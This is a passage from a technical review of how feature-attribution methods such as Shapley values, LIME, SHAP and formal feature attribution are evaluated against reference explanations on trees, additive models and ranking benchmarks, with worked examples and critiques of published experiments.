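Both conflicts can occur in one prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a function of four features that returns x1 AND x2 if x3 = 0. If x3 = 1, it returns x1 when x4 = 0 and x2 when x4 = 1. At (0, 0, 1, 1), the reasons are {x1, x2} and {x2, x4}. Feature x4 is therefore relevant but scores 0, while x3 is irrelevant but scores 0.083. Another function in the paper returns 1 only if x4 = 1 and exactly one of the other three features is 0. At (1, 1, 1, 1), x4 is irrelevant but has the largest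 score, 0.17, while the other three features score −0.12 each.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with these conflicts exist for arbitrarily many features, but the proof doesn't establish how common the conflicts are. For four features, they show that an irrelevant feature receives credit in at least about 250 of the 65,536 possible functions. They describe this lower bound as loose, and the true number is probably much higher, since even plain AND has the conflict.

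### Average effects and guarantees

The calculations are correct, but they refute Shapley values only if an attribution is supposed to identify which features guarantee the prediction. Both approaches start from the outputs that remain possible when a given set of features is known. Shapley values use the average of these outputs, while sufficient reasons depend only on whether they all equal the prediction. At (1, 0), learning x1 = 1 before x2 raises the average output from 0.25 to 0.5, while learning it after x2 = 0 changes nothing. The Shapley value of x1 is the mean of these two effects, 0.125. So x1 affects the expected output, although it is never needed to guarantee the prediction.

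Huang and Marques-Silva object that advocates of Shapley values promised a score of 0 for any feature without influence. The null-player axiom guarantees this only for features that never change the value function. A follow-up, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), considers the further objection that other definitions of Shapley values exist, and defends the version under attack as well established.

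The conflict disappears if the value function v(S) is 1 when the values of the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. The Shapley formula then gives (0, 1) at (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) at (0, 0). Learning another feature's value never removes a guarantee, so no feature has a negative effect that could cancel a positive one. Irrelevant features always score 0, and relevant features always score more than 0. The counterexamples therefore count against averaging outputs in the value function rather than against the Shapley formula.

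### Turning reasons into scores

*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) defines a feature's formal feature attribution as the share of sufficient reasons that contain it. It also defines a version that weights each reason by the inverse of its size. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) studies unnormalised forms of both scores and adds a third, the responsibility index, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest reason containing the feature.

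In their example, a model approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. For an applicant who meets every condition, the sufficient reasons for approval are {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {balance}. The table also gives the scores at (1, 1, 1) for the function that returns x2 or x3 depending on x1.

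| Rule | Age, purpose, credit score, balance | x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reasons | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 |
| Share, weighted by size | 0.17, 0.17, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Responsibility index | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

The first rule treats age and credit score alike, although credit score is enough to secure the loan by itself and age is not. The third rule does not account for x2 being in both reasons. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls formal feature attribution an "unbiased" measure, but that holds only if every reason deserves the same weight.

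Biradar and colleagues show that each rule is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms, so the axioms don't determine which rule to use. They also prove that some reasonable requirements conflict. Suppose scores must total 1, irrelevant features must score 0, and a feature's score may depend only on the reasons that contain it. In the running example, x2 must then score 1 at (1, 0) and x1 must score 1 at (0, 1). At (0, 0), each feature is in exactly the same reason as before, so both must score 1 and the total is 2. The size-weighted share avoids this by dividing by the number of reasons, which makes a feature's score depend on reasons that don't contain it.

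Yu and colleagues used formal feature attribution as the reference for LIME and SHAP on boosted trees trained on 11 tabular datasets. The rank correlation with the reference ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME and from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP, averaging about zero for both. Yu and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP are often wrong. But LIME and SHAP estimate other quantities, and the comparison discarded the signs of their scores. The results show that the three kinds of score disagree, but the disagreements are errors only if formal feature attribution is the right target.

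Biradar and colleagues tested the rules on classifiers whose main feature is known. These classifiers decide by race on realistic rows of the COMPAS data and by meaningless synthetic features on unrealistic rows, a design meant to fool LIME and SHAP. All three rules ranked race first in at least 84 per cent of test rows. LIME never ranked it among the top three, and SHAP ranked it first in 41.6 per cent. This supports using reasons to find a feature that decides the prediction almost alone. The three rules gave similar results, so the test does not help to choose between them.

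Logical reasons also depend on which inputs count as possible. Under the standard definition, a reason must guarantee the output for every combination of feature values, including those that never occur. If x1 and x2 were always equal, x1 = 1 alone would guarantee the output at (1, 1), but the standard definition would still require both features. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that ignoring such constraints can greatly increase the number of redundant reasons. Ignoring them may also distort formal feature attribution in practice. For one COMPAS defendant recorded as African American, Yu and colleagues report that the most important feature is the column "Asian", whose value is 0. The calculation includes people recorded as both African American and Asian, who presumably do not appear in the data.

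### Consistency and sufficiency

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) replaces the guarantee with two probabilities. Sufficiency is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies has the same prediction. Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation has the same prediction. In both cases, the other input comes from the population on which people will use the model.

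At (1, 0), the explanation x2 = 0 has a sufficiency of 1. With independent features, the explanation x1 = 1 has a sufficiency of 0.5, because it also applies to (1, 1). In the dependent data used earlier, (1, 1) is four times as common as (1, 0), so the sufficiency of x1 = 1 falls to 0.2.

If the explanation is a decision path, the two measures are equal, because a path applies to exactly those inputs that follow it. Both equal 1 when a tree explains its own predictions. When a tree approximates another classifier, both equal 1 minus the average Gini impurity of that classifier's predictions within the leaves.

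A perfect result does not make the path a good reference. The path for (1, 0) in tree A scores 1 despite its redundant condition, and a list of all feature values would also score 1. Consistency does not separate good attributions from bad ones either. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Its scores add up to the prediction minus a constant, so inputs with identical scores must have identical predictions. The same argument applies to path scores, and even to a method that always gave the whole difference to the first column of the table.

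Estimating the measures takes a lot of data, because an explanation must occur at least twice in the sample. For a tree with 2,048 leaves, trained on census incomes, Dasgupta and colleagues needed 4,300 rows to get an estimate of 0.9, although the true value was 1. SHAP's scores rarely repeat exactly, so its estimated consistency on the same dataset was 0.02. Grouping similar explanations raised the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.95, depending on the grouping.

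### The cost of finding reasons

Finding one sufficient reason in a single tree takes little computation. We start with the features on the decision path fixed, free them one at a time, and leave a feature free if no leaf with a different output can be reached. Izza and colleagues show that the time grows at most with the square of the tree's size, and removing redundant features took them well under a second per tree on average. Freeing the features in a different order can produce a different reason, and the number of reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features.

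For a single tree, we can find the relevant features without listing the reasons. Each of the lists described earlier contains the features that keep the input out of a leaf. A feature is relevant exactly when it appears in a list that has no other list as a proper subset. An evaluator can therefore check quickly whether an attribution credits irrelevant features.

Ensembles are much harder because, as with exact Shapley values for a predicted class, we cannot treat the trees separately. Yu and colleagues used boosted models with 25 trees of depth 3 per class. With up to eight leaves per tree, 25 trees allow about 4 × 10^22 combinations of leaves, though many combine leaves that contradict each other. Researchers therefore translate the ensemble into logical formulas and use a solver. Yu and colleagues computed exact scores for their tabular datasets and for images of 10 by 10 pixels. On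 these images, a search limited to 20 minutes gave rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.92 with the exact scores. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, they used the approximate scores from a two-hour search as the reference.

The smallest set of features that guarantees a decision is easier to find for additive models. Suppose a model adds up one term per feature and approves an application if the total reaches a threshold. For each feature, we calculate how far the total could fall if that feature took its worst value. A set of features guarantees approval if the possible falls from all the other features add up to no more than the margin above the threshold. To find the smallest such set, we let features vary one by one, starting with those that could lower the total least, and stop before their combined possible fall exceeds the margin. The features still fixed are the smallest set.

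For neural additive models, which add up one small neural network per feature, earlier work had shown that the number of solver queries needed to find a smallest reason grows only linearly with the number of features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that the search can require exponentially many queries once the networks take several features each, even if that number has a fixed limit. The proof concerns neural networks, but shallow boosted trees are also sums of parts with a few features each, so limiting their depth may not make the search easy either.

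The check takes even less computation if few interactions overlap, or if the evaluator accepts a stricter test that takes the worst value of a shared feature separately for each part of the model, even if those values contradict each other. For boosted trees, this would mean adding up the values of the worst leaf still reachable in each tree. A set of features that passes the stricter test guarantees the prediction but may include irrelevant features, so the test cannot establish which features are relevant.

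### What a set of features can check

Sufficient reasons can show whether an attribution credits irrelevant features. This check is least controversial for a feature that the model's output never depends on. If a feature is irrelevant only to the prediction being explained, penalizing an attribution for crediting it assumes that attributions should describe which features guarantee the prediction. Exact Shapley values would fail the check at (1, 0).

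Logical reasons cannot be used to check the order of attribution scores, even for an additive model. Suppose five binary features add 7, 4, 3, 3 and 3 points when they equal 1, and the model approves an applicant with at least 11 points. An applicant with all five features has five sufficient reasons for approval: the 7-point feature with the 4-point feature, the 7-point feature with any two of the 3-point features (three reasons), and the 4-point feature with all three 3-point features. The 4-point feature is in two of the five reasons and each 3-point feature is in three, so formal feature attribution gives 0.4 to the 4-point feature and 0.6 to each 3-point feature.

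This may help to explain why Yu and colleagues found rank correlations between −0.13 and 0.05 when they compared formal feature attribution with LIME and SHAP on logistic regressions that predict software defects. Exact Shapley values reproduce the terms of such models on the log-odds scale, so this low agreement is at least as much reason to doubt the reference, formal feature attribution, as to doubt SHAP.

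A sufficient reason also doesn't give the sign of a feature's attribution. Suppose a model approves an applicant if x1 + x2 is at least 5, where both features range from 0 to 10 and average 5. The model approves an applicant with 4 on each, and the only sufficient reason contains both features, because changing either to 0 would reverse the decision. Yet both values are below average, so both terms are −1 when we measure them from the mean.

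Reasons also contain no information about size. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that a sufficient reason guarantees the predicted class but not the model's confidence in it. Two applicants who have the values in a reason share that reason, even if the model gives one a 51 per cent chance of repaying the loan and the other 99 per cent.

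## Experiments that take the reference from a trained model

In four experiments, researchers trained a model, took a reference from it, and measured how closely LIME, SHAP and similar methods agreed with that reference. The references were the set of features a model used, the terms of additive models, path scores, and path frequencies (the share of splits on the decision path that test a feature). None of the experiments used exact Shapley values or sufficient reasons as the reference.

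### Recovering the words a classifier used

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early test when they introduced LIME in 2016. They trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions, in which most weights are zero, to separate positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs. They limited both kinds of model to ten words per prediction. The words a model used for a given review were the reference set, and the score was the share of them that appeared in a ten-word explanation. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the words for both kinds of model on both datasets. A greedy method that removes one word at a time did worse on the trees than on the logistic regressions, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged.

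This is good evidence that LIME finds the words that matter, but the test is lenient. If a prediction used four words, an explanation could list those four plus six irrelevant ones and still score 100 per cent. The score also does not depend on the order, sign or size of the attributions. For tree A at (1, 1), a method would pass by listing x1 and x2, whether it divided the output equally or gave nearly all of it to one feature. The test therefore does not measure how well a method shares out a joint effect, which is the main difficulty with trees.

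LIME also had a favourable baseline. For text, it deletes words from a review to create altered copies, so it measures each word's effect relative to the word's absence. The term w_j·x_j in a logistic regression has the same baseline, because x_j is 0 when the word is missing. Deletion is more restrictive for trees. A tree often tests for words that a review does not contain, and LIME cannot score those words because there is nothing to delete. Since LIME still recovered over 90 per cent of the reference words, the reference sets for the trees cannot have included many absent words, even though a missing word can decide which branch a review takes.

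### Additive models on 40 datasets

Rahnama et al. tested scores as well as sets of features. They trained linear regressions on 20 datasets, and logistic regressions and naive Bayes models on 20 others. They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and permutation importance with the models' own terms, using the log odds for the two classifiers. LIME and KernelSHAP each used 5,000 samples per explanation. They measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation between the absolute values, averaged over the test rows. Rahnama treats an average above 0.7 as a pass.

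| Explained model | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

LIME and SHAP passed the test on every linear regression model. On the Audit dataset, the highest average correlation was 0.075 for logistic regression (LIME) and 0.061 for naive Bayes (SHAP). Rahnama et al. say that even the best methods found the correct ranking for fewer than 10 per cent of the Audit test rows, but an average correlation does not measure the share of rows ranked correctly. They conclude that people should not rely on these explanations for high-stakes classification.

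That conclusion is surprising, because a logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale. On that scale, a method that uses only a model's outputs cannot distinguish it from a linear regression. If the method succeeds on one and fails on the other, the difference must come from the data or from how the evaluators set up the comparison.

Six of the 20 classification datasets have only numerical features, and the other 14 include categorical ones. Averaging the published scores for individual datasets separately within each group gives very different results.

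| Explained model | Datasets | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 numerical | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 14 with categories | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Naive Bayes | 6 numerical | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 with categories | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.13 |

With logistic regression, LIME does almost as well on numerical data as it did with linear regression. On data with categories, all three methods do about as well as a random ordering. Rahnama et al. name categorical features as one factor that lowers the scores, but the difference between the two kinds of data suggests that these features account for most of the failure. An experiment on synthetic data supports this. Rahnama et al. started with 40 numerical features and converted more and more of them into categories, and the scores of all three methods fell even for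 linear regression.

Further evidence comes from an earlier version of the study, in which Rahnama and colleagues (2021) reported much higher scores on the same 20 classification datasets. On Audit, for example, permutation importance scored 0.703 with logistic regression, compared with 0.029 in the later version. On the six numerical datasets, the permutation scores for both logistic regression and naive Bayes are identical to three decimal places in the two versions. On the other 14, every permutation score changed, and the average for logistic regression fell from 0.48 to 0.03.

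The most likely cause of the drop in scores is an unreported change in how the code handled the categorical columns, although both versions describe the same encoding of categories. Two documented changes between the versions cannot explain the drop. The later version explains the predicted class rather than always class one, but in a two-class problem this only reverses the signs of the log odds, and the comparison ignores signs. It also uses more thoroughly tuned logistic regressions, but naive Bayes was not tuned this way and its scores fell too.

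### Why categories upset the comparison

Even with consistent code, the reference is hard to defend for categories, because the terms of their yes-or-no columns start from zero instead of the mean. Suppose 80 per cent of a bank's applicants are domestic and 20 per cent are foreign, and a logistic regression gives the two columns weights of 0.5 and −1.5. For a domestic applicant, the model's terms are 0.5 and 0, so the reference ranks the domestic column first. Measured from the column averages, as in a Shapley calculation, the scores are

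domestic: 0.5·(1 − 0.8) = 0.1

foreign: −1.5·(0 − 0.2) = 0.3

The order reverses, although both lists describe the same model correctly.

The weights are partly arbitrary. Every applicant has a 1 in exactly one of the two columns, so we can add 1.5 to both weights and subtract 1.5 from the intercept without changing any prediction. The weights become 2 and 0, and the reference score of the foreign column for a foreign applicant changes from −1.5 to 0. A different form of regularisation (the penalty on large weights used in training) could produce such a shift, which would change the "correct" explanation.

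An evaluator can remove this problem by measuring each column's contribution from its average and adding up the columns for each original feature. For the domestic applicant, the total is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 with the first weights and 2·(1 − 0.8) + 0 = 0.4 with the second. An evaluator who measures from zero and treats each column as a separate feature grades the methods partly on the choice between the two sets of weights, which has no effect on the model's output.

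### Failures that encoding does not explain

Some scores on numerical data are also too low. The numerical features have a mean of zero, so exact Shapley values of a logistic regression's log odds equal the reference, and KernelSHAP's regression fits a linear function exactly. Yet SHAP scored only 0.461 on the Haberman dataset. Sampling error cannot explain this score, because the dataset has three features and so only eight subsets to evaluate. The background data probably had a different mean, or SHAP did not explain the log odds.

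The paper does not rule out the second possibility. It suggests in its conclusion that LIME and SHAP fail because they fit linear models to predicted probabilities, but states in its description of the method that they received the log odds. If so, fitting to probabilities cannot be the cause.

Other results also suggest a fault in the set-up. Increasing the sample size from 5,000 to 7,000 sharply lowered the scores of LIME and SHAP on the Donor and Loan datasets. Rahnama et al. suggest that more samples may widen the neighbourhood that an explanation covers, but this should not lower the scores, because a logistic regression's log odds have the same slope everywhere. Rahnama et al. also attribute the low scores on two datasets to the models' poor accuracy, but the reference comes from the trained model, so a correct explanation would match it even if the model were inaccurate.

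For naive Bayes, part of the gap arises because an exact Shapley calculation subtracts each term's average over the data, while the reference does not. The terms are log likelihood ratios, whose averages need not be zero even when the features are centred. Unless these averages happened to be zero, even an exact calculation would not match the reference on any of the datasets.

The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its authors draw. LIME and SHAP ordered the features well for linear regressions, and LIME also did so for most logistic regressions on numerical data. The failures on data with categories are not good evidence against the methods until someone repeats the test with a matched baseline and grouped columns.

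### A ranking tree with four splits

Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage applied the same idea to trees. They used MQ2008, a benchmark of search queries and documents in which each document has 49 numerical features, such as how well its title matches the query. They explained a decision tree of depth 4 and a LambdaMART model, an ensemble of boosted trees trained to rank documents. The test set had 156 queries and 1,963 documents.

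They compared two versions of LIME adapted to ranking, using path scores and path frequencies as the reference explanations. LIRME divides each feature into four ranges and fits a sparse linear model to the predicted scores of altered documents. EXS replaces randomly chosen features with their averages and explains how far a document's score falls below that of the top document for the query.

| Explained model | Measure | LIRME, path scores | EXS, path scores | LIRME, path frequency | EXS, path frequency |
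|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 4 | rank correlation | 0.293 | 0.303 | 0.291 | 0.300 |
| Tree of depth 4 | AUC | 0.652 | 0.697 | 0.650 | 0.680 |
| LambdaMART | rank correlation | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.142 | 0.135 |
| LambdaMART | AUC | 0.567 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0.595 |

AUC measures how well an explanation separates the top features from the rest, and a random ordering would score 0.5 on average. Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage call the rank correlations negligible and conclude that both explainers need improvement.

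For the small tree, this is too harsh, because the reference makes a high correlation almost impossible. A path has at most four splits, so at least 45 of the 49 features have a reference score of exactly 0 and tie for last place. Suppose an explainer puts the four path features first, in the right order, and gives every other feature a small but distinct score. The squared deviations from the average rank then add up to 2,210 in the reference and 9,800 in the explanation, and the correlation is

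√(2,210 / 9,800) = 0.47

This is the highest value that an explanation without ties can reach. Many paths in the tree use fewer features, which lowers the limit further. One path tests only one feature and has a limit of 0.24. Weighting the tree's leaves by their shares of the training data gives an average limit of about 0.37, so the reported averages of around 0.30 are roughly four-fifths of that limit.

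In the paper's worked example, both explainers rank the feature with the largest path score first, and their next two features are also on the path, but their rank correlations with the path scores are only 0.400 and 0.487. EXS can exceed 0.47 only because ties in its explanation raise the limit. Both explainers also had high AUC scores when the comparison used only the most important feature.

### Errors in the reference and the comparison

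Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage use the term "impurity scores" for ordinary path scores. At the first split of their worked example, the impurity measure, squared error, rises from 0.425 to 0.563, but the feature's score is 0.231, which is the change in the node average.

Readers can also correct the double-counted step in the example by using the paper's drawing of the tree. The averages along the path are 0.375, 0.606, 0.532, 0.589 and 0.659, so the four scores should be 0.231, −0.074, 0.057 and 0.070. Added to the root average of 0.375, they give the leaf value of 0.659. The chart of the example shows the same scores, apart from rounding, but its feature names differ from those in the tree. The explainers' charts use the same substitute names, so this is probably only a labelling error. The correlations would be meaningless if the columns had shifted in the reference but not in the explanations.

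The LambdaMART results have a different weakness, which is that they come from a model that ranks poorly. It contained only three trees and scored 0.066 on NDCG, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is high when relevant documents appear near the top. This doesn't invalidate the test, since a reference taken from a poor ranker still describes that ranker, but the results provide little evidence about the models that people use. In a later experiment on the same benchmark, a LambdaMART model with default settings scored 0.79 on the NDCG of its top ten documents.

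The comparison between the two explainers is also unreliable. The second version of the paper says that LIRME beat EXS on LambdaMART by every measure, but in its table EXS has the higher AUC with both references. LIRME's lead in rank correlation is 0.002 with path scores and 0.007 with path frequency, while the standard deviation across documents is about 0.15. The difference is too small to support the paper's finding that the better explainer depends on the model.

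### LambdaMART on three benchmarks

Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström, in *Local Point-Wise Explanations of LambdaMART* (2024), repeated the comparison with stronger models and more explainers. They trained LambdaMART on MQ2008, Web10K (from Microsoft's Bing search engine) and Yahoo's ranking challenge, which have 46, 137 and 699 features in the versions they used. The reference was path frequency, averaged over all the trees. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares the number of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. As a control, they included a method that assigned random scores.

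| Method | MQ2008 | Web10K | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Permutation importance | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| LIRME | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| EXS, based on scores | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |

All the methods in the table did far better than chance. LIRME scored 0.46 on MQ2008, compared with 0.142 in the 2022 experiment, although tau is usually smaller than Spearman's correlation for the same pair of lists. The scores are not strictly comparable because the models and the versions of LIRME differ. Still, the increase suggests that the earlier result was not a general limit on explaining LambdaMART.

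If no tree tests a feature, changing its value never changes the output, so permutation importance gives the feature exactly 0, as the reference does. A linear model fitted to random samples usually gives it a small score instead. This difference gives permutation importance an advantage that has little to do with explaining individual documents. The advantage could be large on the Yahoo data, where many of the 699 features may be unused.

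Path frequencies may also vary little between documents once averaged over many trees. An explanation that gave every document the same list of global split counts might then score well. A comparison with random scores cannot rule this out. Comparing the methods with a fixed global list would show how much of their agreement with the reference depends on the particular document.

The best method differed on other measures. One test multiplies the explanation by an altered document and compares the result with the change in prediction. On this test, a rank-based version of EXS was best on MQ2008 and Yahoo, and LIRME was best on Web10K. Rahnama and colleagues reasonably conclude that no method was best in every case.

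One of their measures, "Fidelity", cannot support any conclusion. They define it as the mean squared error between the model's prediction and the sum of feature values times explanation scores, but they count large values as good. Random scores therefore ranked first on MQ2008 (8.66) and Yahoo (8.54), which they call surprising. If we treat the measure as an error, random scores rank last on both datasets, and the rank-based version of EXS ranks first with 3.50 and 2.94.

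### The choice of similarity measure

Rahnama et al. prefer rank correlation for tabular data because people usually see a ranked list of features, and because it can compare methods whose scores are on different scales. They also report cosine similarity, which depends on the relative sizes and signs of the scores but not on their overall scale, and Euclidean distance, which depends on the scale as well. To show that the choice of measure matters, they give an example with three features in which the measures supposedly disagree, but all three measures favour the same explanation when they are recalculated.

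Real disagreements are easy to construct. Suppose the reference is (10, 9, 1).

| Explanation | Rank correlation of absolute values | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 10, 1) | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.4 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 1 | 0.97 | 9.9 |
| (5, 4.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 6.7 |
| (−10, −9, −1) | 1 | −1 | 27.0 |

The first explanation is nearly right but swaps two features of almost equal importance, and rank correlation penalises it heavily. The last one has every sign wrong but gets a perfect rank correlation because the comparison ignores signs. For a rejected loan applicant, such an explanation would present every reason for rejection as a reason for approval.

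The measures also disagree in the experiments. For logistic regression, LIME had the best rank correlation (0.258), permutation importance the best cosine similarity (0.253) and SHAP the best Euclidean similarity (0.503). For linear regression, SHAP's rank correlation was 0.92 but its cosine similarity was only 0.075, and permutation importance had a cosine similarity of −0.342. Lists of absolute values cannot have a negative cosine, so this comparison must have kept the signs. With centred features, exact Shapley values would have a cosine of 1. SHAP's 0.075 therefore suggests that the signs or baselines did not match, even though SHAP passed this part of the experiment.

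Ties also cause problems for rank measures when the reference comes from a single tree or a sparse model. Measures that concentrate on the top of the list avoid some of this problem. Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues used two such measures in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*. The model they explained was an additive ranker with one small neural network per feature, and they took the reference from the networks' outputs. Rank-biased overlap compares the top features of two lists at every depth and gives more weight to the first few. The paper's formula for it omits the overlap between the lists, presumably because of a misprint, and would give every explanation the same score. Overlap AUC makes the same comparison but weights all depths equally.

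A random explanation gets about half of the maximum overlap AUC, because two random lists of M features share on average k/M of their top k features, and this fraction rises to 1 at full depth. The choice between the two measures also affected the results of this experiment. New variants of LIME were usually best, but for some sample sizes LIRME and EXS did best on rank-biased overlap when explaining documents ranked second.

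No single measure suits all these references. For a small tree, an evaluator could first check whether the explanation finds the features on the path, listing no more features than the path tests, and then compare order and sign within that set. Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage used the top five features by default, but no path in their tree tests more than four, so the fifth feature in the reference was chosen arbitrarily from those with a score of 0. Reporting the best attainable score and the score of a random list would have shown that a correlation of 0.30 was not negligible for this tree.

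### From simple models to complex ones

The sanity-check argument is that a method which fails on a simple model is unlikely to do well on a complex one. This is plausible if the method itself caused the failure. If a method gives the wrong sign to a term in a linear regression, even with the right baseline and correct code, it has a fault that will remain when it is applied to a forest.

The experiments do not yet provide such a case. Permutation importance had the lowest average score of the three methods for linear regression and for naive Bayes, but it agreed best with path frequencies on two of the three LambdaMART benchmarks. Its poor results on simple models did not predict its rank on complex ones. This does not disprove the argument, because the references differ, but it shows that a low score can depend as much on the reference as on the method.

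Akhavan Rahnama and Bütepage suggest that explanations get less accurate as models become more complex, because both explainers had lower rank correlations on LambdaMART than on the single tree. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and one of them hardly worked as a ranker. The references also have different numbers of tied features, which changes the highest correlation an explainer can reach. Explainers scored higher on the larger models of 2024, which does not fit the suggestion well.

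Success on a linear regression doesn't show how a method handles interactions. With a shared baseline, partial dependence, Shapley values and permutation importance would all score perfectly on every linear regression, although they divide the joint effect in AND by different rules. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) makes the general point that no unique additive explanation can perfectly characterise a model with non-additive parts.

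Success on simple models can still help check that the software uses the intended output scale, background data and signs, which matter just as much for a forest. It also supports using a method on complex models when interactions contribute little to the prediction. Evaluators can study how quickly this support weakens as interactions grow by using models in which they control the interactions' strength.

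## Experiments with functions whose formula is known in advance

To control how strongly features interact, a researcher can write down a function, such as f = x1 + x2 + 5·x3·x4, and derive the reference explanation from its formula. The explainer can then be applied to the function itself or to a model trained on data that the function generated. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) does both in every synthetic experiment. When the function itself is explained, any mismatch with the reference comes from the explainer, whereas with a trained model it may also arise because the model did not reproduce the function.

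An evaluator who compares attributions with the function itself still has to choose a baseline and a rule for dividing interactions. For example, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* defines a component's importance as the change in output when that component is altered. Like permutation importance, this definition does not divide interactions, so exact Shapley values would fail the test on any function with interactions.

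### How a trained tree departs from the formula

Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the function is x1 + x2, which has no interaction. A learning algorithm limited to three leaves could split on x1 at 0.5, and then split only the left branch, on x2 at 0.5. The average outputs in the leaves are 0.5 and 1 on the left, and 1.25 on the right. In this tree, x2 affects the output only when x1 is below 0.5, so the tree contains an interaction that the function lacks.

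For the input (0.8, 0.8), the tree outputs 1.25, and its average output is 1. The expected output is 1.25 if only x1 is known and 1.125 if only x2 is known.

| Reference | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of the function | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shapley values of the tree | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |

An evaluator who took the reference from the formula would find errors of about 0.11 and 0.24 in a perfect explanation of the tree.

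A tree can also miss an interaction. The exclusive or (XOR) of two binary features is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If all four inputs are equally common, a split on either feature leaves an average of 0.5 on both sides, so it doesn't improve the fit. An algorithm that requires every split to improve the fit will stop at the root and output 0.5 for every input. The correct score for both features in that tree is 0, even though XOR depends on both.

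Several benchmarks explain a trained model but take the reference from the data, as did the simulations that tested Local MDI+. In one set of tests, *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) uses datasets that come with an intended ranking of four features instead of a function. It trains tree ensembles on the data and compares explanations of them with numbers chosen to fit the ranking, such as 4, 2, 1 and 0. The numbers are the same for every input, so they would be a poor reference for individual predictions even if the ensemble had learned exactly what the dataset designers intended.

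*A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) generates about 4,000 datasets from combinations of 12 rules and trains a random forest on each. It uses the forests' accuracy to select 11 datasets of graded difficulty and gives the harder ones more weight in the final score. But a dataset counts as hard when the forest fails to learn its rules, and the rules are then a bad reference for explanations of that forest. The paper compares LIME with Anchor, a rule-based explainer, but reports no figures, so it does not yet provide evidence about explanations of trees.

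### The derivative as a reference

Riccardo Guidotti's *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (2021) introduced SENECA, a set of generators that produce synthetic classifiers together with their explanations. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) describes the image generator. Its classifier detects a fixed pattern in a grid of cells, and that pattern is the reference explanation. Another generator takes its reference from rules. If those rules are the paths of a decision tree, the reference can include redundant conditions, which such paths often contain.

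According to Rahnama, Guidotti's reference for numerical data is the derivative of the generating polynomial with respect to each feature, taken at the point on the classifier's decision boundary closest to the input. Rahnama's objection to this benchmark is an instance of the blame problem and concerns a neural network trained on the generated data. It does not apply if the explainer runs on the generated classifier itself, because the polynomial is then the model.

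Another weakness of using a derivative as the reference is that it measures a slope instead of a contribution. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* that the two can have opposite signs. For f = x² at x = −2, the slope is −4, but the feature contributes +4 to the output relative to zero. An explainer that correctly reported this contribution would have the wrong sign according to the derivative.

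The derivative is no use for decision trees. A small change in a feature normally leaves the input in the same leaf, so the output does not change and the derivative is 0. The only exceptions are inputs exactly on a threshold, where the output jumps and has no derivative. The same is true of a forest or a boosted model, because a sum of step functions is a step function. Taking the derivative at the decision boundary is even worse, because a tree's decision boundary consists entirely of thresholds.

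One could replace the derivative with the change in output over a finite step, divided by the length of the step. For a tree that outputs 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it, and an input of 0.4, a step of 0.05 gives a slope of 0, a step of 0.2 gives 5, and a step of 0.5 gives 2. The reference explanation would therefore depend on the evaluator's choice of step.

Using the direction of the nearest boundary does not work either. Suppose a tree outputs 1 when x1 and x2 both exceed 0.5. At (0.6, 0.9) the nearest boundary is the threshold on x1, so x1 gets all the credit, and at (0.9, 0.6) x2 does, although the output requires both features in each case. At (0.2, 0.1) the nearest boundary point is the corner (0.5, 0.5), where the boundary has no single direction. An explanation of a tree trained on Guidotti's data can therefore be compared only with the slope of the polynomial, which describes the function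 rather than the tree.

### Matching terms that contain several features

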